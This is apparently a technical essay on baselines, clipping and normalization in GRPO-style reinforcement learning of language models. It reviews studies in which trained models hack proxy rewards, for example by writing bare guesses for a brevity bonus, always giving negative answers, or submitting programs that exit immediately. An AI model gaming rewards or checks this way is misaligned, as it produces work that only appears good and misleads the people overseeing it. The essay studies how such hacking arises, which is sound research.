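Sampling responses takes a lot of compute, so many training programs take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the policy has changed, and the rest of the batch comes from an older version of it. In some systems, sampling and training run at different speeds, so even the first step uses old responses. Researchers call this off-policy training. It violates the second premise of the proof, that the samples come from the current policy.

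### Correcting old samples with a ratio

Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that produced the responses. The standard correction multiplies each response's update by an importance ratio, which compares how likely the response is now with how likely it was when the program sampled it:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Averaging over old samples then gives

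$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\rho\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}\, \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta J.$$

The old probabilities cancel, provided that the old policy could have produced every response the current one can. The baseline again multiplies scores that average to zero, so it still doesn't change the expected gradient. This is also true of the leave-one-out mean. The siblings' rewards now estimate the old policy's expected reward, but a baseline doesn't have to be accurate to leave the expected gradient unchanged.

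The exact ratio is impractical because it is a product with one factor per token. If each token in a 1,000-token response has become 1% more likely, the ratio is about 21,000. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that the variance of such products typically grows exponentially with length. PPO and GRPO therefore give each token its own ratio, $\rho_t$. This biases the update, because the text around each token still comes from the old policy. The bias enters only through the rewards. If we hold the text before a token fixed, the token's ratio makes the scores average to zero again, so subtracting a baseline still adds nothing to the update on average.

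### Clipping makes the baseline matter

PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy, and GRPO copies its rule. For each token, the program maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearer limit. A typical $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If the advantage $A$ is positive, the token's probability can rise until its ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is constant at $1.2A$, so the token's gradient is zero. If $A$ is negative, the gradient disappears once the ratio falls below 0.8. A token that has moved in the wrong direction keeps its gradient, so training can still reverse the move.

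On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. On later steps, the baseline affects the expected update because it sets the sign of the advantage, which determines which clipping limit applies. Suppose the ratio of a token in the toy policy's honest response has risen to 1.3. If the honest response was sampled with three poor responses, its advantage is +0.3, and clipping removes the token's contribution to the update. If it was sampled with three hacks, its advantage is −0.3, and the token gets its full downward push. Clipping has therefore removed the upward push that would have offset the downward one.

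The earlier example with one correct and one wrong answer shows the effect on the average. Suppose the old policy was correct 30% of the time and the current one 50%. The true gradient is 0.25, and the ratios are 1.67 for the correct answer and 0.71 for the wrong one. The table gives the expected update for several fixed baselines.

| Baseline | Exact ratio | Ratio with clipping | No ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
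| −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.55 |

With a baseline of 0.3, the update stops because the correct answer's probability ratio has passed the upper clipping limit and the wrong answer's has passed the lower one. With a baseline of −1, both advantages are positive, so only the upper limit applies. The wrong answer's ratio is well below that limit, so its gradient raises the answer's probability and moves the policy back toward the old one.

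A group average lies between the lowest and highest rewards in the group, so with 0/1 rewards it can't make a correct answer's advantage negative. The size of the baseline still affects the expected update. If the current policy were correct 40% of the time, the program would clip only the correct answer, and the expected update would be $0.24b$ for any baseline $b$ between 0 and 1.

### Old samples without a ratio

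Some methods use old samples without any ratio. The average score is then no longer zero, and the effect of the baseline has a simple form. The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\log \pi_{\text{old}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\log \pi_\theta]$, and only its second term depends on $\theta$. So

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[r \log \pi_\theta\big] + b\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \Big).$$

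The baseline adds $b$ times the divergence to the objective, so a higher baseline pushes the policy away from the old one and a lower baseline holds it closer. The divergence is at its minimum when the two policies are equal, so its gradient there is zero, which agrees with the on-policy proof. In the last column of the table, the baseline adds $0.2b$ to the update.

Arnal and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method called Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), which uses the group mean minus a constant $\delta$ as the baseline. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arnal and colleagues wanted to prioritize learning from good responses and justified the method by analyzing bandits. Yao and colleagues rewrite AsymRE as ordinary group-mean REINFORCE plus a term that imitates the old policy's responses. In the formula above,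 lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds a penalty of $\delta$ times the divergence.

A bandit example from the same paper shows why this can help. Three responses have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the old policy produces them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. Suppose training uses only these old samples, with their mean reward of 0.58 as the baseline. The expected pushes on the three logits are −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. These pushes don't change as the policy changes, so the policy converges to the second-best response, which the old policy produced more often than the best one.

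If the baseline is lower than 0.58 and no higher than any reward, the update is zero when

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\frac{r(y) - b}{J_{\text{old}} - b},$$

where $J_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy's expected reward. With a baseline of 0, training ends at 83% for the second-best response and 17% for the best, and the expected reward is 0.83 instead of 0.80. With a baseline of −1 the policy stays so close to the old one that its expected reward is only 0.67. With fresh samples at every step, following the expected update would lead to the best response in all three cases.

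Cao and colleagues prove more generally that, without a KL penalty, the optimal policy can be a stationary point of this kind of update only if the weights on its old samples are proportional to the exact ratios. With a penalty for leaving a reference model, the right baseline can also make the optimal policy stationary. At the optimum of the standard RLHF objective, the reward minus the penalty is the same number for every response. If the baseline equals that number, every advantage is zero, so the policy doesn't move, whichever policy produced the samples. Any other constant would give every response the same nonzero advantage, which moves the policy when the average score isn't zero. The right value is therefore essential here, although any constant will do on-policy. The group mean of the penalized rewards gives that value.

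Lowering the baseline below this value moves the stationary point. Cao and colleagues interpret the shift as pessimism, a standard precaution when a program learns from a fixed dataset. A pessimistic program avoids responses that the data barely cover, because it may overestimate their value. With the shift, their performance guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy one wants to match, rather than every policy the model could represent.

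*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently compared AsymRE with GRPO on training with stale samples. AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher on four of them, including MATH-500 (79.2% against 70.2%), and lower on the other three, which were harder competition sets.

A group's advantages can still sum to zero off-policy, but this no longer guarantees a balanced update. *ASymPO* (2026) argues that without ratios, responses with positive advantages can end up on a different probability scale from those with negative advantages. Their contributions to the loss may then no longer offset each other, and training can become unstable.

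### Group-mean REINFORCE as an off-policy method

Yao and colleagues also derive the group-mean update without assuming anything about where the samples came from. They start from an objective that maximizes reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_t$. Its solution $\pi$ satisfies, for any two responses,

$$r_i - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_t(y_i)} = r_j - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_j)}{\pi_t(y_j)}.$$

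If we square the difference between the two sides, sum the squares over all pairs in a group, and take one gradient step from $\pi_t$, the step is proportional to $\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$. The group mean appears because each response's reward is compared with every other reward in the group.

This gives the update a rationale on old data, but the update doesn't equal the gradient of expected reward. Yao and colleagues offer no convergence guarantee, and in their own bandit, skewed data can lead to the wrong response. They conclude that off-policy training needs either a limit on each update or some reweighting of the data.

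Their experiments support the first remedy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with deliberately stale samples. REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. GRPO, a version without normalization, and a version that also dropped the ratios but kept the clipping rule performed almost identically. The clipping rule therefore mattered a great deal, while the ratios made hardly any difference. Widening the clipping limits from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning without making it unstable, except when all the data came from the initial model.

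### Random rewards as a test

One way to detect whether clipping biases the update is to train with rewards that carry no information. If a fair coin flip gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward is 0.5 for every policy, so the true gradient is zero.

When rewards are coin flips, subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation keep the expected update at zero. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and every response has the same chance of each reward, so each response's advantage averages zero whatever its text. Multiplying the advantage by a ratio or dividing it by the response's length doesn't change this, as long as the program hasn't already trained on that response's reward. The coin-flip test therefore can't detect the biases that come from dividing by the standard deviation or by length. It can detect clipping, because clipping drops samples according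 to the sign of their advantage.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this test with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics. Its initial accuracy was 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Random rewards raised its accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, rewarding a particular wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

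These results raise two separate questions: why the policy changed at all, and why the change raised the score.

### Why a change could raise the score

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, far more often than those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

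Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the problems.

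Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended, are consistent with this. Rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

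The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format lowers the base model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain only restores the accuracy it has without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a standard prompt.

So a gain on MATH-500 doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned to reason better. *Mirage or Method?* also links such surprising results to how well the pretrained model already does on the task. But contamination, habits and prompt formats can explain only why a change in the policy raises the score, not why rewards assigned by coin flip would move the policy in that direction.

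### Does clipping cause the change?

Shao and colleagues propose clipping as the answer. Under random rewards, a token's positive and negative advantages cancel on average while its ratio is within the limits. Once the ratio rises above 1.2, clipping drops the positive advantages, so on average the remaining negative ones push the token's probability back down toward its old value. Below 0.8, clipping drops the negative advantages, and the positive ones push the probability back up.

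This pull affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. The upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.85 would be 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can reverse a fall in its probability but never a rise. A token with a probability of 0.02 is pulled back down once its probability rises above 0.024. Shao and colleagues conjecture that over many batches this asymmetry concentrates the policy on what it already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes writing code.

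They tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. One switched it off in the code, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one gradient step, which keeps every ratio at 1. None produced a robust improvement. The average token probability rose with clipping and stayed about constant without it.

This is less conclusive than it looks, because the changes in batch size also cut the number of gradient steps by a factor of eight, giving those runs less opportunity to drift. Disabling clipping in the code made runs vary greatly with the random seed, and some reached high accuracy. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* nevertheless states the clipping explanation more firmly. It also recommends training with spurious rewards as a routine control, which seems wise whatever the mechanism.

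In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion. They repeated the random-reward training several times with and without clipping. Unclipped runs often improved, while clipped runs could get worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping, and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

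The repeated runs are good evidence that gains don't require clipping, but the calculation is weaker evidence. It compares average magnitudes, but under random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero despite its large magnitude. Accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a bias in a constant direction grows linearly. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would therefore match it after about 17² = 289 steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. The calculation also uses the network's learning rate as the step size in a simplified model where every token has its own logit, although the two are different quantities.

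Chen and colleagues offer another explanation for the gains, based on how much advantage correct responses lose when rewards are random. With $n$ correct responses in a group of $K$, the expected loss is $n(K-n)/K$. They argue that this loss is smaller for stronger models, which are therefore more likely to improve. But $n(K-n)/K$ is also the total advantage that correct responses would get from a perfect checker, so random rewards remove the whole signal on average, for strong and weak models alike. The smaller loss may explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

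Chen and colleagues' experiments complicate the contamination explanation. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped random-reward training, before its gradients exploded. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, didn't gain in the same way, so contamination doesn't seem to be enough to produce a gain. It is unclear whether contamination is necessary, because Chen and colleagues say the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

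The two groups agree on one effect of clipping. Chen and colleagues found that the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell with clipping and rose without it, which fits the rise in token probabilities that Shao and colleagues saw. If the same thing happens when rewards are informative, clipping would hold back a reward hack that the model rarely produces and help entrench one that it already produces often.

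### Bias or noise?

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, a method that approximates natural policy gradient. PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. RLOO and REBEL raised accuracy only when the rewards were correct.

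Subtracting a group average can't explain this difference, because RLOO does that too. Oertell and colleagues attribute the difference to heuristics such as clipping and normalization. Normalization alone keeps the expected update at zero under random rewards, which leaves clipping as the possible source of bias.

But one rise and one fall don't demonstrate a bias, because noise alone can send two runs in different directions. Detecting a bias would require averaging over many seeds. The flat RLOO runs suggest that RLOO's random steps had less effect in this setup, but they don't necessarily show that GRPO's steps had a preferred direction. Oertell and colleagues' bandit experiment is more direct evidence of bias. With two equally good arms, GRPO favored whichever was more likely at the start, and REINFORCE did not.

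Even a consistent change in average accuracy wouldn't prove that the gradient was biased. Suppose a model uses a method 80% of the time, and noise is equally likely to raise or lower the corresponding logit by 1. The probability becomes either 92% or 60%, which averages 76%, even though the average logit hasn't changed. In the same way, noise could raise the average score of a model that starts with an unsuitable format or habit.

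Lowering the learning rate, which can help separate noise from a difference in expected updates, doesn't work well here. Smaller steps reduce the noise but also keep the ratios within the limits, so clipping stops acting. A better test would run many seeds with clipping on and off, keep the number of gradient steps the same, and compare the average changes in token probabilities and accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the cause of the gains an open question, partly because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

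## What experiments show about reward hacking

According to the algebra, a run that only subtracts the group mean should hack whenever following the exact gradient of expected reward leads to a hack. Fixing the reward should then stop the hacking, even if the baseline stays. Experiments support both predictions. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, however, can make hacking worse, and it may sometimes lead a model to a shortcut that doesn't maximize the proxy reward.

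### Hacking with a centred-only advantage

Measuring reward hacking requires a true reward to compare with the proxy. Asking people to judge every stage of a training run is expensive, so researchers often use a larger reward model, called the gold model, as a substitute for people's preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used a gold model in experiments with Dr. GRPO, which centres rewards without rescaling them.

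The main task was summarizing Reddit posts. The gold model compared two summaries of each of about 116,000 posts, and a smaller model trained on those comparisons supplied the proxy reward. The measure of true quality was how often the gold model preferred the fine-tuned model's summary to a human-written one.

Pythia 1B started with a win rate of 15.7%. With groups of eight, the rate peaked at 55.8% and then fell to 21.0% by step 2,000, averaged over three runs. The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward fell sharply.

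So a model can hack its reward severely without any normalization. The runs clipped at 0.2 and penalized drift from the starting model. Ono and colleagues tried six strengths for that penalty and kept the one with the best gold win rate, so a careless choice of strength didn't cause the decline.

The same method gave very different results elsewhere:

| Task | Model | Win rate before | Win rate after |
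|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% |

All six rows use a group-mean baseline with eight responses, so the baseline can't explain why three end with gains of 38 to 54 points and two end below the starting model. The quality of the proxy might explain the difference, since each setting had its own reward model.

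Ono and colleagues also varied the group size for Pythia 1B while keeping the batch size fixed. The final win rate was 26.2% with groups of four, 21.0% with eight and 23.2% with 16. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs with groups of eight (a standard deviation of 5.4 points), so they don't show that group size mattered. One might expect it to matter if comparing completions within a group drove the hacking.

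A small bandit experiment in the same paper removes the group. It has eight actions. The proxy and the true reward agree on whether six of them are good or bad, but the proxy gives its highest scores to the other two, which are worse than average under the true reward. The policy starts uniform and follows the exact expected gradient, with no sampling, noise or clipping. It still converges on the two overrated actions, and the true reward collapses.

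Ono and colleagues attribute hacking to advantages with the wrong sign, which make training reinforce responses it should discourage. In their Pythia runs, the share of wrong signs grew as Dr. GRPO training went on. The sign depends on the group mean, but a wrong sign is only one way a wrong reward can affect training. In the toy case with honest, poor and hacked responses, plain REINFORCE, which doesn't compare responses with a group, has no negative weights, yet its expected update favors the hack just as much.

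The common precaution of maximizing the group's total advantage under the worst plausible reward model fails here, because that total is zero under every reward model and so training has nothing to improve. The paper's method instead weights each response separately, according to how small a change to the reward model would flip the sign of its advantage. With this weighting, Pythia 1B finished at 60.0%.

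### A shortcut that pays better than solving the problem

Developers often combine correctness with a second reward, such as a bonus for short answers. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) added 0/1 bonuses of this kind with the same weight as correctness. In mathematics, one bonus rewarded responses under 200 tokens, and another rewarded any negative final answer. The second was deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the problems had negative solutions. In programming, one bonus rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, and another required under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program achieved.

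The table shows the share of held-out problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts. The last column shows the results for a repaired reward, explained below.

| Bonus | Qwen3 model | Before | Correctness only, GRPO | With bonus, GRPO | With bonus, Dr. GRPO | Repaired reward, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.174 | 0.453 |
| Short answer | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.581 |
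| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.494 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.632 |
| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.132 | 0.355 |
| Under 60 ms | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.391 | 0.595 |
| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.335 |
| Under 3 ms | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.585 |

With the brevity bonus, most of the trained models wrote only a guess, about nine tokens long. With the second bonus, nearly every final answer was negative, and with the fourth, most programs exited immediately.

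Dr. GRPO did about as badly as GRPO. Their scores differ by at most 0.041, and neither is consistently higher. All runs had the same training budget, but the comparison doesn't match them on proxy reward or distance from the starting model. The Dr. GRPO runs also dropped the division by response length. Mathematics responses could have at most 512 tokens, and the untrained models averaged nearly 500, so the limit probably cut off many of their answers. A model trained on correctness alone is therefore a better reference than the untrained model.

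The collapsed policy earned more reward than the policy trained on correctness alone, so any method that maximized expected reward would favor it. After training on correctness alone, the 1.7B model answered about 31% of the mathematics problems correctly per attempt and gave negative answers 3.6% of the time, so its two rewards averaged about 0.17. The collapsed Dr. GRPO model, which always answered negatively, was right 2.6% of the time, for an average of 0.51.

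A perfect solver would score (1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525, and so would a model that always gave a negative answer and got it right whenever the solution was negative. In practice, always answering with a negative number does better, because real models fail many problems but can easily write a minus sign.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* analyzes a policy with three choices: an honest attempt, a shortcut and a useless response. The shortcut always earns the bonus, while an honest attempt sometimes fails. The paper proves that if both rewards have equal weight, expected GRPO updates eventually lead the policy to the shortcut from any starting point. The proof extends to Dr. GRPO and to the exact policy gradient.

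In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45% chance of an honest attempt and a 5% chance of the shortcut. The paper applies each method's expected update, using groups of eight, and counts the steps until the shortcut's probability reaches 99%.

| Update | Steps to 99% |
|---|---|
| Exact policy gradient | 19,637 |
| Dr. GRPO | 22,445 |
| GRPO | 10,235 |

Dr. GRPO takes 8/7 as many steps as the exact gradient, as expected from an update 7/8 as long. GRPO takes about half the steps. In all three cases, the probability of the honest attempt rises and then falls. If the true reward is 90% correctness and 10% bonus, the true reward also rises, then falls to 0.19, while a policy of honest attempts would earn 0.83. The exact gradient is enough to produce this rise and fall, which resembles the one in the summarization runs.

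### The same baseline with a repaired reward

The last column of the larger table reports results for a different reward with the same training method. A wrong response gets 0, a correct one gets 0.5, and a correct one that also qualifies for the bonus gets 1. The method still subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so it scores responses relative to one another, as before. Yet accuracy stayed close to the level of correctness-only training, and answers under the brevity bonus were still 33% and 44% shorter for the two models.

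Another version of the repair in the same paper rewarded only responses that were both correct and negative. On about 95% of the problems, no response could earn a reward, so those groups provided no learning signal. The 4B model still learned to give negative answers 76% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 0.051. Wrong negative answers never earned a reward, so the habit presumably spread from the few problems where a negative answer was correct.

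Ono and colleagues report a similar contrast for learned rewards. They kept Dr. GRPO but periodically retrained the proxy on the policy's recent summaries, so it stayed accurate as the policy changed. The final win rate for Pythia 1B rose from 21.0% to 57.6%. The 57.6% figure comes from a single run, but the gap is several times the spread between the original runs.

### When the division favors the shortcut

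One defense is to give the bonus less weight than correctness. This works with centred-only advantages. If no response can earn both rewards and an honest attempt succeeds with probability $\rho$, the expected update favors honest attempts as long as the bonus's weight is less than $\rho$ times that of correctness.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the effect of giving a bonus a smaller weight. If no response in a group of eight solves the problem and one earns the bonus, that response's advantage is 2.65 whether the bonus is 1 or 0.001. Most groups on hard problems are like this.

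*Multi-Reward Hacking* calculates the largest bonus, relative to correctness, at which training still ends with honest attempts:

| Success rate of honest attempts | Centred-only | GRPO, mostly honest start | GRPO, mostly shortcut start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means that any bonus smaller than the correctness reward is safe, and 0 means that even the smallest bonus tested, a thousandth of the correctness reward, was unsafe. So the division protects honest attempts when they usually succeed and undermines them when they usually fail. The earlier example, which compared a guaranteed reward of 0.1 with an unlikely reward of 1, had the same structure, with groups of two.

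For a single prompt with fixed rewards and large groups, the division only rescaled the update. Here, the reward for an honest attempt is uncertain, because the model controls whether it makes the attempt but not whether the attempt succeeds.

A run with the 1.7B model fits the last row of the table. GRPO trained the model on a proxy reward of 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times the bonus for negative answers, and it again ended up answering negatively almost every time. Based on the held-out figures, that policy gets a proxy reward of about 0.12. The same model trained only on correctness would get about 0.28, so the run ended with less than half the proxy reward it could have reached. The stronger 4B model, trained with the same reward weights, kept solving problems and scored 0.616.

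The division is a plausible cause, but the evidence doesn't prove it, because the paper ran Dr. GRPO only with equal weights and so has no centred-only run for comparison. The shortcut may also have had a higher expected reward early in training, when four attempts together solved only 14% of the problems. A run could have settled on negative answers before the model learned to solve more problems.

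### Small gaps scaled up to full size

The division magnifies small gaps between graded rewards, as it did with the bonus for brevity among wrong answers. A small gap that comes only from a reward model's quirk, such as slightly higher scores for blurred backgrounds, can get as much weight as a real difference in quality.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, propose this explanation for hacking in image generators, because reward models often give similar images almost the same score. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with groups of 24 on two proxies. One measures whether the requested text appears correctly in the image, and the other, GenEval, checks for the requested objects, including their number and position. They measured image quality with other reward models, which they didn't optimize in training.

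| Training on | Method | Proxy | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Before training | 0.58 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text | GRPO | 0.93 | 4.67 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text | No division | 0.92 | 4.88 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text | No division, with penalty | 0.86 | 5.08 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Objects | Before training | 0.63 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
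| Objects | GRPO | 0.95 | 4.80 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Objects | No division | 0.94 | 4.91 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Objects | No division, with penalty | 0.81 | 5.15 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |

Removing the division improved every quality measure in the table at nearly the same proxy reward. On the text task, it recovered about half of the lost aesthetic score but only 13% of the lost HPSv3 score. All the quality scores remained below those of the untrained model, so the division explains only some of the hacking here.

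These runs had the same number of steps and almost the same proxy reward, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but the table doesn't report the spread across repeated runs or the distance from the starting model. The runs with a penalty are harder to interpret. Their images score about as well as the untrained model's or better, but their proxy rewards are also lower, so they may have optimized less.

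He and colleagues contrast their fix with Pref-GRPO, a method that replaces each image's score with its win rate within the group. By their account, it also aims to stop small, meaningless score gaps from steering training. Pref-GRPO tries to reduce hacking by making the reward itself relative, which is hard to reconcile with the view that relative scoring causes hacking.

Only consistent errors cause hacking in this way. Random errors slow training but average out, as they did for coin-flip rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures this slowdown in models that recommend films. The usual method scores each list against the suggestions of one randomly chosen Reddit user, and the choice of user accounts for 85% of the variance in the advantages. When the reward counted everyone's suggestions, training reached the same recall (the share of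 people's suggestions that the model's list contains) in 25% to 53% as many steps. For three model sizes trained until neither method improved, the two methods' final recall on the film data differed by less than one percentage point.

The same paper shows why 0/1 rewards limit the problem. In a group of eight that contains both 0s and 1s, the standard deviation always lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can favor one group over another by a factor of at most 1.51. With finer-grained rewards, the standard deviation can vary much more. If 40 people answered a request and the reward is the share who named a title, a title that one person named can earn the same advantage in its group as a title that all 40 named earns in another.

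In one run with such averaged rewards, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But in the recommendation study, dividing by the group's standard deviation helped a two-billion-parameter model with either kind of reward once list length was controlled. These experiments measure recall, not reward hacking, but they suggest that the division can be useful.

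*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* found more hacking under RLOO than under GRPO, the opposite of what one would expect from the image experiments. One possible reason is that the division protected honest attempts in some rows of the table of safe bonuses and undermined them in others. But RLOO and GRPO implementations usually differ in several ways, so the division may not be the cause of a difference in either direction.

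### What a study needs before it can blame relative scoring

A useful first check is to estimate the expected proxy reward of the hacked policy and of an honest one, using fresh samples and no baseline. If the hacked policy gets more reward, as it did with the equally weighted bonus for negative answers, maximizing expected reward explains the hack. If it gets less, as in the 0.9 and 0.1 run, something in the training method may have caused the hack.

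The amount of optimization matters just as much. In the three-choice calculation, GRPO reaches 99% shortcuts after 10,235 steps, when Dr. GRPO is still well short of that, although both end with the same result. The summarization runs looked excellent at their peak and poor at step 2,000. Comparing runs at equal step counts can make an optimizer that is merely faster look more hackable. It is better to plot true reward against both proxy reward and KL divergence from the starting model, as Ono and colleagues do.

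The runs should also differ in only one component. Switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO changes two, because it removes both the division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards and the division by response length. A clean test would take a single gradient step on each batch, so that clipping has no effect. It would also leave out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, because dividing by the standard deviation changes that penalty's relative strength. The reward has to depend on each response alone, and the code has to handle groups with identical rewards, which give no policy gradient, the same way in every run.

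Measuring true quality requires a judge that played no part in training. In the summarization experiments, the gold model had labeled the proxy's training data and guided the choice of settings, so Ono and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Gemma 3, a model from another family. Gemma 3 ranked the methods in the same order as the gold model and gave the Dr. GRPO summaries a win rate of only 13.3%.

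Repeated runs are essential because chance can decide which behavior takes over. *Multi-Reward Hacking* simulated a policy that started with equal chances of two equally rewarded behaviors. Across 1,000 random seeds, each behavior won about half the time under all three group methods tested, so running each method only once could have produced any combination of winners.

The most direct test would replace the group mean with a baseline from outside the group, such as a critic or a running estimate for each prompt, and leave everything else unchanged. None of the hacking experiments above does this. Bereket and Leskovec made the closest comparison, between PPO and group methods, but they measured calibration instead of hacking. To test for hacking, one could train a coding model against tests with a known loophole, using both kinds of baseline and many seeds. Repeating the experiment at lower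 learning rates would help show whether any difference came from noise or from the expected updates.
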